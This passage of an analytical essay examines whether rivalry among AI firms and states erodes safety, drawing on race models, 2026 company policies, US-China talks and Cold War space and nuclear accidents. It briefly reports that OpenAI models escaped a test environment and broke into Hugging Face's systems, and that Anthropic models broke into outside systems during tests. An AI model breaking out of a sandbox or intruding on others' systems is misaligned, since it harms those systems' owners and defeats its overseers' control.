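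Companies have also begun to report serious failures. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then announced that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure made Anthropic's less damaging, because Anthropic would not be the only developer admitting to an embarrassing failure.

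OpenAI went further in August, after finding that Astra, then an unreleased model, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level its framework calls critical. The company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also required new monitoring of its most capable models during training and testing, and expected staff to stop an activity if they could not rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes of an alert.

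Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety. Its main rival did not join the pause. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

OpenAI's two-week pause is evidence against the strongest form of the racing argument, that no company can slow down unless the others do. But the pause was small. Two weeks is about 3 per cent of the 18-month takeoff in Gan's scenario, and OpenAI continued its other research and product work.

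Competition for staff may have encouraged the pause. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. If skilled people prefer careful employers and can easily move to a rival, competition for them gives a company a reason to be careful, apart from what its customers want.

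Customers have occasionally rewarded restraint too. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks. But Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported. The public could easily see this refusal, so it is a poor guide to how customers treat less visible precautions against rare disasters.

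### How much of the effort goes to safety?

Very little public evidence shows what share of their resources AI companies devote to safety. Neither Anthropic's 2026 policy nor OpenAI's 2025 framework reserves a minimum share of staff or computing power for it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals at relatively low cost. Without published figures on these shares, outsiders cannot tell whether a growing safety team is growing faster than the rest of the company.

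In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team working on the control of superintelligence 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised amount. The promise was also for a fixed quantity, which would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the total grew. If the total grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2 per cent.

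In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. The percentage applies only to monitored use, so Constantin's (2026) description of it as "a fifth of the machine", in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, could mislead. If a company had 100 units of computing power and used 30 to run monitored models, monitoring would use 6 units.

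The rule raises the safety share at first, because OpenAI now monitors work that it did not monitor before. After that, the cost of monitoring grows in proportion to the work it covers, so the safety level rises automatically as the company expands, while monitoring's share of that work stays the same.

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found in 2024 that safety papers made up about 2 per cent of AI research between 2017 and 2022, although their yearly number had roughly quadrupled. Safety research was therefore growing quickly from a small base. Published papers are only a rough measure of the whole field, and a poor one of what companies do in private. The count also mostly predates the commercial race that followed ChatGPT, so it does not show how rivalry affected safety's share of research in 2025 and 2026.

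### Signs of a gap

The companies' own accounts contain better evidence on the safety gap. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Those tests cannot show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

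OpenAI had a similar problem with its rules. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the critical level. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, after finding that Astra might already have reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold. OpenAI also had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

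In these cases, safety fell behind capability at particular moments. They are not enough to tell whether the gap is widening overall, because no agreed scale measures both. OpenAI paused to let safety catch up, and its new monitoring may have closed part of the gap that the break-in exposed.

Some of the gap would exist without any competition. Anthropic points out that, according to the research organisation RAND, meeting a security standard designed to keep out the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A company with no rivals could not meet it either, but it would lose less by waiting because nobody would overtake it in the meantime.

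### Attempts to slow down together

If each company fears slowing down alone, they could slow down together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The letter asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that these means matter because firms find it harder to hold back when they cannot see each other's progress. Forlini reports that Pachocki also called for tools to coordinate pacing across companies and countries.

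Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law for the most advanced developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

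Only the waiting period acts directly on speed. Four to six waits would add up to about a year if none of that time overlapped with work the company would have done anyway. In Gan's scenario, a delay of that length still left a 47 per cent risk, so much of the danger would remain even if everyone obeyed the rule.

A fixed wait is easy to check, but it may be too long for a harmless model and too short for a dangerous one. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, prefers to define pacing as taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard. Her definition ties the wait to how dangerous the model is, but somebody has to decide when the model has met the standard. If the company decides, it faces the same pressure that Karnofsky described.

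David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show why racing firms may sincerely want rules that bind everyone, but an established company that wanted to burden smaller competitors would ask for rules too. The details of a law are better evidence of motive than the request for one. For example, a waiting period that applies only to the strongest models mainly restricts the companies proposing it.

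On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the signatories commit to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

The accord could still raise the safety level, especially at companies that have done little so far. One signatory, xAI, had received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers two months earlier. But the other four companies in the lower half of that table did not sign, and three of them are Chinese. Because the accord is among American companies, it cannot reassure anyone whose main fear is losing to China.

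### Why the record cannot settle the cause

The companies blame competition for some of these changes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". His statement is evidence, since he knows how the company made the decision. But it also suits the company, which looks better if it gave up a promise under pressure from rivals than if it did so because keeping the promise had become expensive.

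Anthropic's announcement of the new policy lists three causes, and only the third clearly involves rivals. The company found its danger thresholds too ambiguous to persuade others to act. It faced a political climate hostile to regulation. It also doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone, partly because other developers might not follow and partly because some of the security measures do not yet exist.

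Other things besides competition changed at the same time. As models approached the danger thresholds, promises that had not held up any work in 2023 threatened to stop valuable work. A company without rivals would have faced the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic was in the middle of its dispute with the Defense Department when it published the new policy. The safeguards also have several possible causes. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after a break-in and after finding that Astra might be dangerous, and new laws pushed several companies to publish frameworks.

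To isolate the effect of rivalry, a researcher would need to see how the same company behaved without it. Hill and Stein came close by using as a comparison the structural-genomics groups, which cared little about being first. There is no such group among the developers of the most advanced AI. All nine companies in the institute's table have rivals, so comparing them can show at most how companies differ within a race.

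A narrower comparison might be possible within a single company. It may have a long lead in one dangerous capability and close competitors in another, and it decides on safeguards for each. If it regularly published how much time and computing power it spent on testing in each area, researchers could check whether it tested less where competition was closer. They would still have to account for the fact that some dangers might be harder to test for.

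## Whether results about firms hold for states

Companies, scientists and racing drivers compete under rules that an outside authority can enforce, but the United States and China do not. Each country may also fear defeat more than any company does. Several researchers have therefore built race models for states, and some of their results differ from those for firms.

### How states differ from companies

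| Difference | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Higher enmity | Less safety, because losing is worse |
| No common regulator or court | Less safety, because nobody can set a minimum for both |
| Fear of domination | Less safety, and more reason to attack a rival's project |
| Companies racing inside each state | Less safety, unless the government restrains all of them |
| Secrecy | Mixed: it hides cheating, but also hides how close the race is |
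| A follower that can copy the leader | Mixed: it shortens the lead, but may let the leader slow both |
| More of the harm falls at home | More safety |

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes fewer precautions as enmity between rivals rises. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give an example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. If the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to build it first, but Russia might.

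The FDA could make every company that wanted to sell a vaccine in the United States test it first, but no regulator has that kind of power over both the United States and China. A treaty could take a regulator's place, but AI is a difficult subject for one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by security experts, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would need access to each country's military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems easy to recognise, for example by giving them distinct hardware.

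A state that loses a race may fear for its independence, whereas a company loses profits. James Fearon, writing in the same collection, thinks people exaggerate this danger. He argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or intercept them in flight, so even a much stronger state could not safely invade. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe. If they wrongly think a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, they may still rush their own project or attack the rival's.

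Companies within each country still race each other, so a cautious government has to slow down several developers at once. It has the legal power to do this, which no company has over its competitors. A government also has more to lose, because a company can lose no more than it is worth, while a country's losses keep growing with the damage. If a $100 trillion disaster hurt everyone in the world equally, Americans would bear about 4 per cent of it, or $4 trillion.

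### When safer technology leads to bolder use

Stafford and colleagues model two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with some chance of moving up after every period. A state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. The first state to use the technology successfully wins and receives 0, while the loser receives −e, where e is enmity. If there is a disaster, both states receive −1, which is always worse than losing.

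In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. Each has a 25 per cent chance of moving up after each period. The weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster whenever a state uses it. The table shows how the danger of the most powerful version affects the chance that the whole race ends in disaster. These chances are calculated from the model's rules for the safest equilibrium.

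| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Wait while one is ahead, and use the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 15% | Use the most powerful version immediately | 16% |
| 5% | Use the most powerful version immediately | 5% |

Cutting the technology's risk from 25 to 15 per cent quadruples the total danger because both states stop being careful, a response known as risk compensation. Even a cut to 5 per cent leaves the race slightly more dangerous than it was at 25 per cent.

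Higher enmity makes this problem less likely, because bitter rivals are already using their most powerful versions of the technology and cannot respond to a safety improvement by switching to a more powerful one. Stafford and colleagues therefore find that safety research is more likely to reduce total danger when enmity is high, although enmity itself never makes a race safer. If the United States and China are as hostile as many supporters of racing believe, sharing safety methods with the other side is less likely to backfire.

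In this model, the most dangerous contestant can be a follower that is only somewhat behind, whereas in most patent race models rivalry is fiercest when contestants are level. A state that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners, and level states may both have a good enough chance of winning to be careful. A capable follower can win only by gambling on technology it barely understands, and it will do so if enmity is high enough. The leader may then hurry as well, partly to finish before the follower causes a disaster. If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the result reverses, because the follower waits unless it catches up.

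Limits on chip exports could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how far behind they leave China. But the model cannot show how much either state would spend on safety, because knowledge arrives at a rate that neither can change.

### What states know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about capability. In their model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of that model but let luck affect the result. A state's score is still its capability minus its precautions. If its score is higher than its rival's by d, its chance of winning is

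1 / (1 + exp(−m·d)).

The number m measures how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 88 per cent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one used by Armstrong and colleagues.

Learning about a rival's capability now has two opposite effects. States cut their precautions to gain an edge if they discover they are equally capable, but have less reason to compete if they discover they are far apart. If we solve the model with m at 10 and enmity at 0.5, two equally capable states each take precautions of 0.40, so the chance of a disaster is 60 per cent. If one is 0.5 ahead in capability, it takes precautions of 0.91 and its rival 0.57, and the chance of a disaster falls to 15 per cent.

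Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, averaged over possible capabilities, a race is safer when both states know each other's capability than when each knows only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. The case where neither state knows any capability, including its own, matters less in practice, because a state usually has some idea of its own capability.

They expect high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one, because everyone knows how to turn resources into progress. Much recent progress in AI has come from using more computing power with known methods, which fits this description. Detailed public comparisons of American and Chinese models could therefore be more dangerous than similar comparisons would be for a technology nobody yet knows how to build.

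Secrecy may also keep a state racing against a rival that has already failed. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared Germany would build one. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

Sarah Kreps takes this concern further in the security collection. She argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in his own paper that speed itself leads companies and countries to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results give some support to openness but none to speed, because they compare levels of information, not lengths of race.

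They also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's system has a large effect on safety compared with the winner's. Each state's precautions then lower its own chance of winning, while some of the benefit goes to its rival. This may describe AI better than a model in which only the winner's system matters, since both countries would probably keep using their own systems.

### Why one model predicts a race and another a moratorium

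*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, compares what a state gets from deploying AGI first with what it gets if its rival does. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the loss to each state from a disaster, I the cost of deployment and S the follower's share of the value. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

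Suppose AGI is worth 100, has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and costs 10 to deploy, while each state loses 200 in a disaster and the follower gets no share of AGI's value. The leader can expect to lose 30 and the follower 80, so each state wants to deploy first even though it expects a loss. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the leader could expect to lose 750 and the follower 800. The advantage of leading would still be 50, because both states face the same expected loss from a disaster. Tan calls the range of cases in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

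A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks a rival's AGI has only a 50 per cent chance of being safe, its loss from following is 100 in the first example, and its advantage from leading rises from 50 to 70. With the larger disaster, the advantage rises to 250, so fear of catastrophe speeds up the race in this case. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) notes that each country sees the other as the problem.

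Tan's main remedies are sharing the prize and making a state liable for the harm it causes. Liability is hard to impose without a common court, but sharing doesn't need one if the states can trust each other's promises. In the first example, giving the follower about 42 per cent of the prize would remove the advantage of deploying first.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two states each choose between racing and pausing. If a racing state wins, its superintelligence has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. The risk is zero if a pausing state wins. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states and shows how large the loss from a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of a safe victory, before a state prefers to pause.

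| | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the value | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but the outcome is twice as uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When the cost lies between a row's two figures, each state wants to do whatever the other does, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms. When the cost is above the higher figure, self-interest alone makes both pause.

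When one state has a large lead, the follower is the main obstacle to a pause. Suppose the winner takes everything and the leader would win 95 per cent of the time if both states behaved alike. In the least uncertain case, the leader pauses however little harm a catastrophe would do. The follower joins the pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe victory would be good.

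The two papers reach different results because they make different assumptions about whether waiting reduces the danger. Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses makes its own system safe, so the danger disappears if both pause. Swapping these assumptions reverses both results. If a pause left the 15 per cent risk in place, the loss from a catastrophe would cancel out of the moratorium model too. If Tan's two states could both wait until AGI was 90 per cent likely to be safe, with an even chance of deploying first, each could expect to gain 20.

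Tan argues that the race has already started, so each side should expect the other to continue. He contrasts this with a model from RAND, in which states choose before a race begins and can settle on restraint if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. RAND nevertheless concludes that states' incentives will continue to favour faster development.

A weakness of the moratorium model is that states that pause go more slowly but can still win, so even if both pause, one of them ends up with a safe superintelligence. A real ban would leave both without one. Whether a state would accept a ban depends on how much it values the present situation, which the model leaves out.

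### What Washington and Beijing have done

Whether one country's restraint would reduce the danger depends partly on how the other country's government responds. Both governments have done some safety work since 2025, and rivalry has affected that work in different ways.

The United States set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. That is less than Alexander's estimate of the annual budget of Apollo Research, a non-profit. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it to examine foreign systems as well as American ones. That September it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In those tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models.

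Rivalry clearly helped prompt those tests, which gave users valuable information. But wanting to expose a competitor's faults gives testers no reason to examine American models as closely, even though those models are more capable and may therefore be more dangerous.

Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 to represent the country among foreign safety institutes. In September a national standards committee issued a new AI Safety Governance Framework, whose principles include preventing loss of control. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The association looks like a response to foreign institutes. Rivalry probably had less influence on the standards, since the Chinese government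 also regulates technology closely for domestic political reasons.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI. They discussed it again in September 2026 during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the American side proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Days later, after Xi Jinping visited the White House, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements, though the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to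 ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the next meeting, in Shenzhen, to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

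Fear of a shared disaster seems to have done more than rivalry to start these talks. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the leaders' agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. Rivalry also helped shape the outcome, because hostile powers especially need to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Exchanging test methods could improve safety in both countries. But the announced measures don't limit the speed of development or give either side a way to check what the other is building. In September, Amodei had asked the UN Security Council for systems that would let governments verify each other's commitments.

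Trump's remark about American leadership is direct evidence that rivalry has hindered binding rules. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law. Competition with China is one obstacle, but companies and politicians also oppose regulation for domestic reasons.

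The two governments also describe the danger differently. In September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and said that China agreed. Hours later, Xi said AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg suggests that such language lets Beijing present itself as the responsible power.

Diplomacy is a less convincing explanation for an essay that Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published in November. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Qiushi's main readers are party officials,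 so the essay may have been meant to influence policy at home as well as opinion abroad. The outcome in the moratorium model depends on how bad each government believes a catastrophe would be, and official warnings like this are one of the few public signs of that belief.

Rivalry has also led China to compete for allies. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of depending on a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not be used to deny countries technology. An organisation that promises access could spread good safety practices, but its members may also resist rules that slow the spread of capable models.

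Wider access to models sometimes helps defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, staff at Hugging Face tried to use closed American models against the attack, but those models' safeguards blocked them. They used an open Chinese model instead, according to Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive.

### Would an American slowdown also slow China?

*America First*, an essay written soon after the AI employees' open letter of July 2026, questions whether China would carry on at the same speed if America slowed down, as opponents of a slowdown usually assume. Chinese companies may owe part of their progress to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If they depend on American models for this, slower American progress would slow China too, even without a treaty.

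Suppose American capability grows by 10 points a year, while Chinese companies gain 6 points a year from their own research and, by copying, points equal to half the American lead each year. The lead would settle at 8 points, where copying adds the other 4 points a year that China needs to keep pace.

| American speed | China's speed without copying | American lead in the long run | China's total speed |
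|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8 points | 10 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 points | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | None: China overtakes after about three years | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 points | 5 |

If the United States slows to 7 points a year, China eventually slows to 7 too, but the American lead shrinks from about ten months to less than four. If the United States slows to 5, China still slows but takes the lead. The United States can therefore slow both countries and keep its lead only if American companies stay faster than China would be by itself.

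Nobody has measured that speed reliably. The essay relies mostly on social media posts and describes its argument as speculation. It acknowledges that Chinese companies have invented methods that American companies now use, and that Chinese models are only months behind American ones even though Chinese companies have less computing power. This suggests that China could make considerable progress without copying. A long American slowdown would also give Chinese companies time to obtain more chips and depend less on foreign models.

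The essay also suggests slowing the release of new models but not their development inside American companies. China would have less to copy, so the American lead might even grow. However, this would not give safety researchers more time before the most capable systems exist. It would delay the dangers of public use, but not the danger that a system escapes or misbehaves inside a company.

Still, the argument weakens Tan's conclusion even if it is only partly right. If slowing the American frontier also slows the Chinese one, American restraint reduces the danger even without an agreement, and the harm from a disaster therefore affects the decision. Copying also lowers the reward for racing, because a lead of a few months is less likely to bring lasting dominance.

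The essay proposes measuring how much of each new foreign model's ability comes from public American models. Researchers could start with abilities that American companies have withheld. If Chinese models improve as quickly at those as at abilities they can copy, an American slowdown would do little to slow China.

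## What Cold War rivalry did for safety in space and nuclear weapons

Nobody knows how the AI race between the United States and China will turn out, but two earlier contests between great powers are over. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to the Moon in the 1960s and competed in nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War. Both contests led to serious accidents and a great deal of safety work. Historians can now see fairly well what prompted that work and whether it came before or after the danger.

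### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in a sealed capsule on the launch pad. Engineers had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure. An electrical fault probably started a fire, and toxic gases killed all three men. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to open, and because it swung inwards, the rising pressure held it shut.

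The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* called the test conditions "extremely hazardous", but NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, and no fire or medical teams were standing by. The board also found signs of hurry. The capsule had arrived from its manufacturer with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and engineers ordered hundreds more after delivery. NASA issued a 209-page revision of the test procedure at 5.30 on the evening before the test. The board concluded that the late revision left staff too little time to learn the procedure but did not contribute to the accident.

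In *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences attributed the failure to overconfidence. All 16 of NASA's earlier crewed flights had used pure oxygen without a fire. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because even if each flight had a one-in-20 chance of fire, there would be a 44 per cent chance of 16 flights without one. Some weaknesses in the capsule also came from efforts to avoid other dangers, rather than from shortcuts. Engineers had rejected a quick-opening hatch because it might open by accident in space, and a fire extinguisher because it might release toxic fumes.

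The best evidence of schedule pressure comes from James Webb, the head of NASA. He told the committee that the redesigned capsule used some knowledge that NASA already had at the time of the fire but could not apply "without major change in the whole schedule". One improvement he cited was removing as much flammable material as possible. Haste may have had nothing to do with the spark, but it seems to have helped leave flammable material in the cabin.

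### The loss of Soyuz 1

Three months later the Soviet Union lost a cosmonaut, and the effect of the race is easier to see in this case. The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, a history that draws on diaries, memoirs and recordings of the flight, describes a spacecraft that was clearly not ready to carry a person. The Soyuz design bureau had attempted three uncrewed test flights. The first craft went off course and was lost on re-entry, the second attempt ended in an explosion on the launch pad, and searchers recovered the third craft from the bottom of a lake with a hole in its heat shield. The Americans had flown ten crewed missions in two years and the Soviet Union none. Soviet leaders wanted a success in time for May Day, in the year of the revolution's fiftieth anniversary.

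Before the launch, engineers reported at least 101 faults in the mission's two spacecraft. The Space Review quotes the diary of Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of training cosmonauts, who admitted that he was not fully confident but saw no strong grounds to object. A month earlier, Kamanin had told Warsaw Radio that unnecessary haste had killed the Apollo crew and that the Soviets were in no such hurry.

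Vladimir Komarov took off on 23 April 1967 and died the next day when his parachute jammed. Investigators concluded that air pressure inside the cabin had squeezed the parachute's container out of shape. According to The Space Review, this could happen only during a descent with an intact cabin, which none of the three test craft had made. At least four drop tests had also missed the fault. Another flight without a crew might well have exposed it, with only an empty capsule lost. A second spacecraft, due to launch with three more cosmonauts the day after Komarov took off, probably had the same defect.

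At least three senior officials objected to the launch, but majorities overruled them. None of the objectors had suspected the parachute. Vasily Mishin, who ran the design bureau, later complained of constant pressure from above. He denied that it had caused the accident, arguing that every supervisor had vouched for his own system. This is a weak defence, since no supervisor wanted to be the one who held up the flight. Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic.

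### Eighteen months without a crew in space

Both countries stopped to fix their spacecraft. NASA removed most of the flammable material, fitted a hatch that opened outwards quickly, and stopped using pure oxygen on the launch pad. It also set up a flight safety office that did not report to the flight managers, the kind of separation that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for work that is hard to measure. Congress added an outside safety panel. NASA's estimate of Apollo's total cost rose by $472 million, or about 2 per cent, mainly because the programme would take longer.

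Soviet engineers changed the shape of the parachute container, polished its walls and began to photograph the packing of each parachute, but they learned less openly than the Americans did. Officials dismissed the chief parachute designer. Engineers privately shared another explanation, that a manufacturing error had left the inside of the container rough and sticky, but fear for their jobs helped keep it out of the official account. NASA was not fully open either. It had failed to tell Congress about a harsh 1965 review of its main contractor, and senators obtained the document through unofficial channels.

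The astronomy programme StarDate puts the Soviet delay at 18 months. The table compares the two pauses of 1967 with those after the three later accidents that killed a crew in flight.

| Accident | State of the race | Months until the country next flew a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1, January 1967 | Both countries aiming for the Moon | 20 |
| Soyuz 1, April 1967 | Both countries aiming for the Moon | 18 |
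| Soyuz 11, June 1971 | Americans had already reached the Moon | 27 |
| Challenger, January 1986 | No comparable deadline | 32 |
| Columbia, February 2003 | No comparable deadline | 30 |

The pauses in crewed flight after accidents during the Moon race were about a third shorter on average than those after later accidents, as one would expect if rivalry made each side impatient. But the comparison covers only five accidents, each needed different repairs, and NASA was already building an improved capsule when the Apollo 1 fire happened.

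Both countries paused flights despite their rivalry, mainly because another disaster could have lost either of them the race. The review board treated reliability as a requirement "common to both safety and mission success". When NASA stopped flying, it could not have known that the Soviets would soon be grounded too. Two weeks before Komarov's flight, NZPA-Reuter's *Apollo Disaster* reported that the defects in the American capsule might have lost the United States first place.

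The wish to win also affected the return to flight. As of November 1967, NASA planned to launch its third Saturn V, the Moon rocket, without a crew. In December 1968, it used that rocket to send three astronauts around the Moon, although two engines had shut down early on the previous Saturn V. NASA changed the plan partly because the lunar lander was late and partly because of intelligence that the Soviets might soon send their own crew around the Moon. The flight succeeded, and Americans landed on the Moon the following July.

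### What the Moon money bought

NASA's share of federal spending rose from 0.9 per cent in 1961 to 4.4 per cent in 1966. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, found that this spending had only modest economic effects, although politicians who call for a new "moonshot" often assume that it made the whole economy more productive.

NASA chose its contractors partly for their promise, so their success does not prove that NASA's money caused it. To get round this, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the technologies a space programme needed. They then used American patents from before 1958 to find the industries and counties that already specialised in those technologies. These industries and counties received far more NASA money once the race began, for reasons that had little to do with how fast they were growing.

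In *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025), Kantor and Whalley say that the favoured industries grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to others. The growth did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties, and firms became larger but not noticeably more productive. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to output. Their 2023 draft had put the figure at $1.60, so anyone who cites the study for large benefits may be using the superseded estimate. Both versions cover only manufacturing, so they can miss benefits from NASA's own laboratories and the universities it funded.

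Kantor told Florida State University (2026) that the race's "geopolitical benefits were real", and a government may think they justified it. NASA's budget also bears on the claim that rivalry funds safety. The Apollo 1 fire happened just after the agency's spending had peaked, in a programme with more than 400,000 workers, so lack of money can hardly explain why nobody noticed the danger of the test.

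### Weapons that were always ready

Unlike a safer space capsule, which was also more likely to reach the Moon, a safer nuclear weapon might be slower to use. Commanders wanted their bombs always to explode on a valid order and never without one, but a device that prevented accidental or unauthorized explosions could also interfere with intended ones.

The earliest American bombs were fairly safe in storage because crews kept the nuclear core separate and inserted it in flight. According to Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, the United States abandoned this practice in 1957 and began building sealed bombs with the core already inside. These were ready for immediate use, which mattered because the country feared a surprise attack. But a crash or fire could now set off the ordinary explosives around the core.

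Weapons scientists began working on this danger before sealed bombs entered service, without a disaster to prompt them. In Nevada in 1955 they began setting off a weapon's explosives at a single point, as an accident might, to see whether a nuclear explosion would follow. The United States later required every weapon to be "one-point safe", meaning that if its explosives go off at one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must be less than one in a million. Designers later learned from computer models that some weapons were more dangerous than they had thought.

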